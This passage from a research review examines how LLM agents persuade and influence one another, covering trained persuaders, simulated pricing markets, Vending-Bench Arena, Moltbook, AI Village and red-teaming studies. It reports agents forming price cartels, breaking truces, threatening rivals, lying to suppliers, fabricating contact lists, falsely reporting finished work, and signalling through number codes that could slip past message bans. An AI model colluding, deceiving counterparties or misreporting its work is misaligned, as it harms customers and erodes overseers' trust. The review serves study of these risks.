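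In runs with one persuader, most agents changed their beliefs, but the number of posts an agent saw hardly predicted its next change. The evidence for a cascade therefore comes mainly from the runs with two persuaders. That evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not control which agents relayed what.

The set-up may also have strengthened the shifts. The researchers gave each agent a starting belief based on its place in the network, and the prompt then described the agent according to its latest score. Telling an agent that it agrees with a statement makes it more likely to agree again, so a small shift could sustain itself.

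The agents seldom said that they had changed their minds, so someone who monitored only their messages would have missed most of the changes. About 12% of the messages softened an earlier position, and only 0.2% reversed one.

### Training models to persuade

Most of these persuaders were general-purpose models prompted to persuade. Training can make a model more persuasive, but the published experiments use small models, and some of the gains have little to do with persuasion.

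In a test that draws on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model to shift a larger Llama model's stance on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds of conversation, training raised its average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Without such training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama shifted the same listener by 0.44 points, GPT-4o by 0.62 and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.27. The listener mattered at least as much. Before training, the three-billion-parameter model shifted Mistral 7B by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 shifted the Llama listener.

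Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained three small models to make others accept false statements, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. The untrained persuaders rarely succeeded more than half the time. The researchers then had each persuader try 11 psychological techniques, including flattery and appeals to authority, and trained it to prefer the messages that had worked. The trained models did better with most techniques, but no technique was best for every kind of fact. With GPT-4o as the listener, for example, an appeal to scholarly authority worked for the statement about Roth, but giving many arguments worked better for a false statement about an art society's official language.

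These two studies rewarded changed answers. Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *GameTalk*, instead trained a three-billion-parameter model on the results of whole games in which it could talk before acting. Its opponent was an untrained copy that never changed. They also added a reward for leverage, defined as

LO = max E[*u*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)],

the best average payoff that any strategy could earn against the opponent's current action probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 2 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Against an opponent equally likely to play each move, leverage is 1. If the conversation makes the opponent play rock 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each, an agent that plays paper averages 1.7.

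In one version of the game, the trained agent could not play paper, so it had more reason to influence its opponent. Its win rate rose from 17% to 57% and its leverage from 1.18 to 1.55. The opponent's model did not change, so what the agent said must have altered the opponent's likely moves. An agent trained without the leverage reward won 42% of games, but its leverage didn't rise.

The result in the ordinary game was more dramatic but is weaker evidence of persuasion. The agent's win rate rose from 31% to 73%, but its leverage fell slightly, from 1.58 to 1.51. The opponent was already predictable before training, and the agent apparently learned to exploit that.

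In a pricing game, the trained agent argued for high prices that would benefit both sellers, then charged less than its opponent. Its earnings rose from −0.12 to 0.44 on a scale where perfect cooperation earns 0.5 and capturing the whole market at the monopoly price earns 1. Its leverage rose by 36%. In a bargaining game, its share of the gains from trade rose from 38% to 82%. These deals required the opponent's agreement, so training the agent changed what the opponent did, although better offers may have contributed as well as better arguments.

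An opponent that never learns is easy to mislead. According to the theory of cheap talk, a player that noticed the trained agent habitually hinting at one move and making another would soon stop listening. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues did not test their agents against people or against more than one opponent.

Developers can also train the listener. Tan and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B only to resist misleading messages. On safety questions, it gave up fewer than 1% of its correct answers, but it also accepted only 1% of valid corrections. They trained a second copy to resist false claims and accept true ones. That copy gave up 14% of its correct answers, down from 94%, and still accepted 70% of corrections. On knowledge questions, it continued to give up 74% of its correct answers, possibly because a small model may not know enough to tell true claims from false ones.

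### Why an answer can change when the action doesn't

These high persuasion rates are compatible with zie1ony's impression that poker agents are hard to talk into folding. In a test with two options, a model that picks the more likely one changes its answer when its confidence in its first choice falls below 50%, but the threshold for changing an action can be very different. When Bob bets 50 chips into a pot of 100, Alice needs only a 25% chance of winning to call. If something Bob says lowers her estimate from 55% to 40%, she will change her answer about who has the better hand, but she should still call.

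The available evidence also differs. Alice can weigh Bob's remark against the cards and the bets, but an argument about geoengineering may be the only new information a model receives, and there is no agreed answer to check it against.

The prompts also encourage different responses. In most stance tests, the argument comes from a user, whom the model was trained to help, while in poker it comes from an opponent, and the prompt may warn that opponents are manipulative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its legal decisions in 11% of trials in one format and 55% in another, with the same kind of argument and the same reasoning setting. Changing who appears to be speaking could plausibly have as large an effect as changing the format.

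A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by replaying one poker decision with and without Bob's remark, while also varying the price of calling, the strength of Alice's cards, and whether the remark comes from Bob or the user. One copy of Alice would estimate her chance of winning and another would choose a move, so that stating the estimate could not influence the move.

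## Simulated markets: collusion with and without conversation

In poker, an agent divides its attention among messages, cards and bets. Sellers in a market may not need messages to collude. Each can see the others' prices and adjust its own in response, so they can end up charging more than competition would allow without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. If agents pay more attention to actions than to statements, as zie1ony suspected of poker players, they should be well suited to tacit collusion.

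### How a high price can hold in silence

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, describe such a market with a standard demand formula. If the sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first sells

*q*₁ = 100*x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1), where *x*ᵢ = e^(4(2 − *p*ᵢ)),

units and earns (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁. A lower price increases a seller's *x* and therefore its sales. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither. With prices rounded to the nearest cent, the formula gives these profits:

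| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. When both charge 1.92, their combined profit is highest, but customers pay 31% more per unit and buy 22% less. If one seller charges 1.92, though, the other earns the most by undercutting it at 1.66. If they compete only once, the high price fails for the same reason Susan and Roberto's promises to work hard did.

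Repetition can rescue it. Suppose each seller charges 1.92 until the other undercuts, and 1.47 forever after. Let δ be the value a seller puts on a unit of profit in the next period, compared with one now, so that a patient seller's δ is close to 1. Undercutting gains 7.3 once and loses 11.4 in every later period, so the high price holds if

11.4 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7.3,

which means that δ must be at least 0.39. If the punishment lasts only one period, after which both return to 1.92, δ must be at least 0.64. A seller that changes its prices every day should pass either test easily, since money tomorrow is worth almost as much as money today.

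Even patient sellers won't necessarily choose 1.92, though. They can sustain other prices above 1.47 in the same way, and each seller has to expect the other to punish a price cut. They could settle both points in a short conversation. Without one, they have to find a price by trial and error and learn from each other's reactions.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that older pricing programs that learned only from their own past profits came to charge high prices in this kind of market. They punished undercutting and then returned to the high price. But such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. A language model can start setting prices without extra training.

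### Two sellers with no way to talk

In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents each set the price for one seller over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods along with its own sales and profits, and it kept notes from one period to the next. The agents could not send messages. Their goal was to maximise long-run profit, and their prompts did not mention a final period or that the other seller was also a program.

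The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profit, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the version about selling more, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69. With the version about profit, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to the joint maximum. When asked, agents given the profit version said in all 20 trials that undercutting would increase sales, so the version about selling more seems to have changed what agents emphasised rather than what they knew.

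In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit version. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price, and the median was 1.72. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. They averaged 27.2, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs or between the two sellers.

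To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers edited the agents' notes. They returned to an early period of a past run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence warning against price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by an average of 0.039. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes in both experiments, so the erasure can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Text can therefore change the price an agent sets, at least when the agent finds it among its own plans.

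The agents' actual punishments were mild. With the profit version of the prompt, agents followed a rival's price cut of 0.10 with an average cut of only about 0.01. Suppose one seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there. At that rate, the other seller's price would drift down to only about 1.87, and the undercutter would keep earning about 39 a period instead of 33.7. Undercutting was also profitable in practice. When agents with different versions of the prompt were paired, the one told that lower prices sell more charged less and earned more.

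In their plans, the agents therefore seem to have overestimated the danger of price wars, unless the averages hide sharp responses to rare, large cuts. This affects whether the result is collusion in the usual sense. Fish and colleagues define collusion broadly enough to cover any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Two sellers that were each too cautious to cut prices would meet this definition, and overcharge their customers, even if neither was responding to the other.

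When Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner was always preferable, the average price hardly changed. This doesn't contradict the theory that very impatient sellers compete harder, because the instruction didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and in this market a high price can hold for any discount factor δ above 0.39. More surprisingly, the instruction made agents 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model reason about it more.

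Bidders can also gain by holding back. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two agents valued an item equally and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit when the prompt stressed that lower bids meant higher profits, but only 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between them.

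### Numbers in place of words

An operator could block ordinary messages, but agents might still pass signals in another form. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Numbers Start Talking*, using GPT-4o in four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The agents exchanged messages in English in some runs and nothing in others. In a third set, each agent had to communicate through strings of ten numbers, to which the researchers gave no meaning. For comparison, other runs included numbers that served no purpose.

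Strings that agents used to communicate were much less random than other strings. When agents repeatedly played a game in which cooperation is always the better choice, 83% of the numbers they sent were 5s. Buscemi and colleagues interpret such regularities as structured signalling, but an agent that sends 5 almost regardless of what it plans to do reveals very little about its plans.

The number codes had only a limited effect on play. Plain English had a clearer effect in ten-round games between an agent told to be cooperative and one told to be selfish. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, these pairs cooperated more in the last round with English than in any other condition. In single-round games, however, English made the same kind of pair cooperate less.

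Buscemi and colleagues also measured how closely changes in cooperation over the ten rounds matched those with English messages. The correlation was 0.49 for ordinary decimal numbers and 0.44 for no messages, so the codes barely improved on silence.

They conclude that restricting plain language may not stop agents from coordinating through implicit codes. Their experiment supports this only weakly, and it didn't test coordination through actions. The agents sent the number strings as messages alongside their moves, and an operator could block those messages. A seller's price is itself a move, so nobody can block it without stopping the seller from trading.

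### Price agreements by email

In Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, each agent runs its own vending machine at a shared location. An agent has a simulated year to make as much money as it can, as in the single-player version that the company's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. The agents can see each other's prices and email one another.

Agents in some groups have used the emails to fix prices. The table combines a summary of the February games by the website Claude World; two of Andon Labs' own posts, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026); and press accounts of the July games.

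| Games reported in | Proposed price agreements | Accepted them | Never took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 |

In February, the four agents agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Without messages, Opus 4.6 could have raised its own prices and waited to see whether its three rivals followed, losing sales in the meantime. By email, it could name the exact prices before any agent took that risk.

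The clearest sign that an email proposing price coordination can change an agent's actions comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 considered whether coordinating might get it reported, decided that coordination was allowed in the simulation, and replied to agree. It then raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%, and later recorded that the collusion had "held perfectly". Wongkamjan and colleagues asked for planned orders in Diplomacy before messages were exchanged, but nobody asked Opus 4.8 for its planned prices, so it may have planned the increase already. However, an increase of that size straight after an agreement is hard to explain any other way.

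Opus 4.8 also used messages to make threats. When a competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that the competitor would run out of money first in a price war and asked it to restore its prices. This is the punishment from the two-seller example, stated in advance. Without messages, the competitor would have had to guess what its price cut might lead to.

The agents reached agreements much more easily than they kept them. According to a TechCrunch story that Reece (2026) quotes, all the agents in one of the July games were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

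Sol cut its price for a bottle of water by one cent, to $2.14, out of a 65-cent margin. Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a cut this small could let one of three sellers with equal shares take nearly the whole market. Sizov (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report it. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

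In theory, a patient Sol might have done better to keep its word. Suppose that undercutting wins a seller the whole market once and leaves it with no profit afterwards. Keeping the agreement brings in a third of the market's profit in every period, which is worth more if

(1/3)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

or δ is at least two thirds. Like the firm in Farrell and Rabin's example that invites its rival to cut output, Sol gained from being believed whether or not it meant to keep its word. The pricing agent that Conchello Vendrell and colleagues trained did much the same.

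Across the six July games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. What the agents wrote about collusion was a poor guide to what they did. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting an agreement as market stabilisation.

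A competitor that stays out of a cartel can profit from it by undercutting everyone else. Fable 5 proposed all the agreements and finished last, behind Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 never accepted Fable 5's invitations and won by charging less, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

There have been few runs, so how often each model colludes is uncertain. In 24 further business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Opus 5 took part in a cartel in all six of its games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, thought about colluding about thirty times across four games and always decided against it. However, the two models faced different competitors, and Opus 5.5 still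 lied to suppliers.

Agents have also fixed prices in simulated auctions. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send each other private messages. The prompts did not suggest coordinating, and told agents they could stay silent. Every model tested still used the messages to agree on price floors and enforce them. Measuring how much the messages raised prices would require knowing what the same agents would have charged without them.

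### Claims that move a buyer's money

When a seller's message leads an agent to make a purchase, that is action-level persuasion. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source simulation from Microsoft for studying such cases. Agents representing customers and businesses can search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and complete a purchase. The simulation is designed partly to measure how vulnerable agents are to manipulation and bias.

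Because the researchers create both the customers' needs and the businesses' offers, they can calculate how good a purchase was for the customer. They can also keep the product and price the same and change only the seller's message. If they add a false claim to have won an award, they can measure how much it persuaded buyers by counting the extra sales, and calculate how much worse off it left those buyers.

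Vending-Bench shows that models can differ greatly in how easily sellers exploit them. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run spent more than $9,000 on a "membership" that one of them offered. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Poor memory may have contributed, since an agent that has forgotten a supplier's record is easier to deceive. On its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 filled its working memory more often and had to summarise it, which Andon Labs suspects lost information each time.

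The agents also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price. The lie seems to have persuaded the supplier, but the supplier might have offered $1.00 to any new customer who bargained.

### What a ban on messages would leave in place

Agents in the market that Fish and colleagues studied exchanged no messages, so banning messages would have changed nothing. If agents respond mainly to actions, visible prices give them most of what they need to collude. In the arena, a ban would prevent explicit proposals and threats, but each agent would still see a competitor raise its price and could raise its own. Agents could send emails in all the arena games, so the results don't show how far prices would have fallen without emails.

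A researcher could compare the effects of messages and visible prices by running one market in four versions, with messages allowed or blocked and competitors' prices visible or hidden. If agents collude mainly by watching each other's prices, hiding prices should make the market more competitive than blocking messages would. Messages might still matter most when a new group of sellers first chooses a price. In that case, blocking messages would delay collusion without preventing it.

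Regulators can't easily hide prices in a real shop, since customers have to see them, but they could test pricing agents in simulation before firms use them. Asking a model about its intentions is no substitute for testing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not, yet agents running on GPT-4 kept prices high. Regulators would also need to test the exact prompt, because an apparently harmless sentence in it changed prices substantially. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who says that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

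Simulated prices may be a poor guide to real ones. Fish and colleagues' market had only two sellers, with fixed costs and demand, and no new competitor could enter and undercut them. The arena had no credible authority, since its management answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act, and never intervened. Some agents reasoned that they were in a simulation and that nobody would be harmed, so they might behave differently if they believed the customers were real. Agents in Vending-Bench are also told to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, an instruction a careful business might not give.

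Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did, as would be expected if the programs were responding to each other's prices. Another study found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, so researchers may soon be able to make the same comparison for language models.

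## Agents observed in real use

### Bargaining over real belongings

Language-model agents have bargained with each other over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 company employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in Slack, a workplace chat program, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

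Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same employees and instructions, though only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

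Better arguments may explain only part of Opus's advantage. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and several bidders pushed the price to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. Opus may have gained by setting higher opening prices or finding keener buyers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the second possibility could inflate its estimates. The employees didn't seem to notice any difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06.

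Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. Aggressive sellers' items went for about $6 more, but these sellers had named higher asking prices in their interviews, and adjusting for that reduced the gain to about $1 (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778). The 95% interval implied by that p-value runs from about $3 less to $4.50 more, so hard bargaining could still have saved buyers as much as using Opus did. People also chose their own instructions but were assigned models at random. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that the model matters than that instructions have no effect.

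### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a forum like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on January 28, 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model memory, tools and a "heartbeat" (a timer that regularly prompts it to read and write). More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to found a religion, publish manifestos against humanity and invent a secret language. This would have been persuasion on a large scale if the agents had talked one another into it.

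People seem to have started much of it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how far humans were directing the agents. An agent that follows its timer should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should not. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap).

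Li classes 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The other 29.9% were unclear. None of the six viral topics Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, which Li attributes to a coordinated bot farm, wrote about 32% of the comments in the early period, almost all of them on one day.

These shares are rough, because faulty software can also make an agent post irregularly. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that human-influenced agents came back first, as expected. But Li also explains a later surge in autonomous agents by saying that they resumed before human operators did and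 didn't need to be reconnected, which conflicts with the first account.

Running on a regular timer does not make an agent independent of people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that hard constraints in the platform's own instructions also changed agents' behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance.

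To find out whether agents influenced one another, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked at what agents wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post. They converted each post into a vector that represents its meaning, and compared the agent's previous 20 posts and next 20 posts with the one it had commented on:

Δ = (average similarity of later posts) − (average similarity of earlier posts).

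A positive Δ means that the agent moved towards the other agent's subject. Δ centred on zero, and its distribution looked much the same when the researchers used a random post from the same day instead. Agents' later posts did not move towards their own most upvoted posts either. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

Their test could easily miss persuasion that changes what an agent does. If a post got an agent to install a program, the subjects of the agent's next 20 posts might not change. There is also some evidence of influence. *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 agents over a month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. Both sets of results could be right. An agent can post more often without changing its subject, or pick up a hostile tone in one thread without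 taking it to the next. The agent's owner may also be the one responding to the upvotes.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) suggests that apparent social learning on Moltbook may be a short-lived response to whatever text is in an agent's prompt, which would look more like imitation than persuasion. Agents also had few sustained arguments in which one could have persuaded another. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that when one agent commented on another's posts, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared Moltbook with a Taiwanese forum for humans and found that the agents reproduced some features of gossip but showed less of the back-and-forth in which people negotiate their judgments of others.

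None of these studies counts how often a post changed what another agent did. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contained language encouraging some action, but that figure measures only attempts.

### Working in the same chat

Agents that work together have more reason to act on one another's messages. In AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, agents from competing companies share a group chat while pursuing goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer and internet access. The project began with four agents and has since grown to 27, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

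An AI Village agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while the group was organizing an event. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every other agent came to believe the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. The o3 agent may not have been trying to deceive the others, since o3 habitually made up placeholder data and then forgot that it was fake. The agents' agreement added no evidence that the list existed, because they were all relying on the same source.

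Newer models may be harder to mislead in this way. In a controlled test described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could detect lies by comparing reports. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while that of the newer Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

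The clearest evidence of influence in AI Village comes from a contest to play as many computer games as possible in a week. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher totals than they would have alone. When the organizers repeated the contest without agents sharing information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found. But Tekofsky gives no figures for the rerun, and the project had only one copy of each model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

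A message can also change an action without persuading anyone. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes an incident in which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned in the chat that a reader had left a philosophical question on Opus's own blog. Twelve minutes later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer the question, "as I mentioned earlier". Sonnet had mistaken Opus's message for its own, and it looked on its own blog for a comment that wasn't there.

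### Agents under deliberate pressure

Shapira and colleagues had 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. People initiated most of the agents' actions, but in several cases agents affected one another.

In the most useful case, a researcher separately asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was using the same manipulative pattern on both of them. Mira agreed and wrote that it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher. Mira's earlier compliance shows how it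 behaved before the warning. The warning changed Mira's stated policy, but only another request could show whether it also changed Mira's actions.

Doug's messages did change Mira's actions when they were working on a technical problem. A person had asked Doug to teach Mira how to download research papers. Doug's first suggestion failed because the website blocked Mira's machine. Doug then suggested another address, which worked when Mira tried it. Cheap talk should work best in cases like this, where both agents want the same result and the one receiving the advice can test it at once.

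Harmful instructions could also spread between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could secretly edit. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, and shared the rules with another agent without being told to. In other tests, agents refused to pass on malicious messages. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of what can go wrong, so these cases don't show how often manipulation succeeds.

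Two agents can also strengthen each other's confidence without adding evidence. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim and congratulated each other, but they had checked it by asking the account that was supposedly compromised. If the claim had been true, the impostor could have given the same reassurance.

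Anthropic built a test around a conflict like one it had seen in real deployment. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first they did not know about one another. When they saw changes to their work, they quickly and wrongly concluded that the others were sabotaging them, and they retaliated. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents left messages that explained their goals, apologized and asked for a human to intervene. Such messages could explain what the agents had misread in one another's actions. Agents running on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

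### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent may sincerely promise something that its software makes impossible. If a chatbot without a scheduler says "I'll remind you tomorrow", it can't keep the promise because it won't run again until someone writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make such promises. Unlike the broken promises that Shi and colleagues studied in games, these are impossible to keep when the agent makes them.

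Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They tested each in five set-ups: an assistant with no tools, one with basic tools such as a clock, and three that added a scheduler, a long-term memory or a way to refer requests to human staff. A reply failed if the assistant promised something impossible, claimed to have done something it had not done, or promised something possible without using the tool needed to do it.

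With no tools and no description of their limits, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done the task in 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also judged the replies. The small models' failure rate may be too high, because the automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human readers considered honest. Adjusting for all such disagreements still leaves a rate of at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the requests, over half of which came from handwritten templates. On requests adapted from voice-assistant commands, the small models failed 26.2% of the time.

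Telling the small models what they could not do reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools. With a scheduler, the failure rate was 14.8%, and a similar description didn't reduce it. Failures fell further when a checker flagged bad replies and the model rewrote them, by 42.5 percentage points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler.

These agents made their promises to users, but an agent waiting for another to "report back when the build finishes" could be let down in the same way. Reports of finished work can be just as unreliable. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent said it had deleted a secret that was still recoverable. An agent would do better to check for a scheduled task before relying on another agent's promise, and to check the file before relying on a report of finished work.

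### Who can cancel a promise

In a group chat, an agent may drop a promise it could keep because someone without the authority to cancel it says to. Suppose Priya asks a shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Tom then writes, "Don't bother." The assistant made the promise to Priya, so Tom's message should not cancel it unless she or the organization has given him that authority. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish people who can cancel a promise from people who can't.

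They scripted 1,440 episodes in a simulated workplace chat and reported results from 1,080 of them. Each began with the same kind of promise. They then varied who tried to cancel it (the requester, a delegate, a colleague, a manager or a bot), how they did so, and whether the assistant's instructions said who had the authority. Six models took part. Without a stated policy, the results included:

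| | Promise dropped though nobody cancelled it | Promise dropped after a colleague cancelled it | Promise carried out after the requester cancelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 83% | 0% |

A colleague's message made the assistants 58 and 66 percentage points more likely to drop the task. That is far more than the persuasion rates in Diplomacy, but a colleague in a workplace chat looks like someone the assistant should obey, while another Diplomacy player is an opponent. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful when a bot announced the cancellation, checking with the requester in 97% of runs.

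Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 69% of promises that the requester had directly cancelled. It would reply that it understood and wouldn't book the room, then book it a few turns later when the agenda was ready. Its reply was therefore poor evidence of what it would do, though nothing suggests it meant to mislead. Most models were also easily persuaded to resume a cancelled task. When the requester cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models did so in 67% to 100% of runs, compared with 8% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

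A paragraph stating who may cancel a promise raised the share of fully correct responses from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It did little to stop Qwen3.5-9B from carrying out cancelled tasks, because that model's main problem was losing track of the cancellation. Wei and colleagues had five models keep a ledger of their own promises, which solved this problem in four of them. GPT-6 Luna responded correctly 49% of the time with the paragraph alone and 83% with the ledger added.

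### Telling influence from coincidence

Influence is especially hard to distinguish from coincidence when two agents run on the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave a branch, or separate line of work, the same name. If one agent had announced that name in a chat and another had then used it, the second agent would have had about a 60% chance of choosing it without reading the message, going by that experiment.

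Observers can also make the reverse mistake and conclude that agents ignored a message they never saw. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which one agent posted a message for its teammates. For 36 agents, the notice about it arrived after they had decided to submit their work, and none of them read it. A log of posts and submissions alone would have made the message look ineffective. The researchers changed the software so that the notice arrived before the next decision.

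To separate influence from coincidence, an operator would need to keep:

- the recipient's plan just before the message arrived, as in the Diplomacy studies
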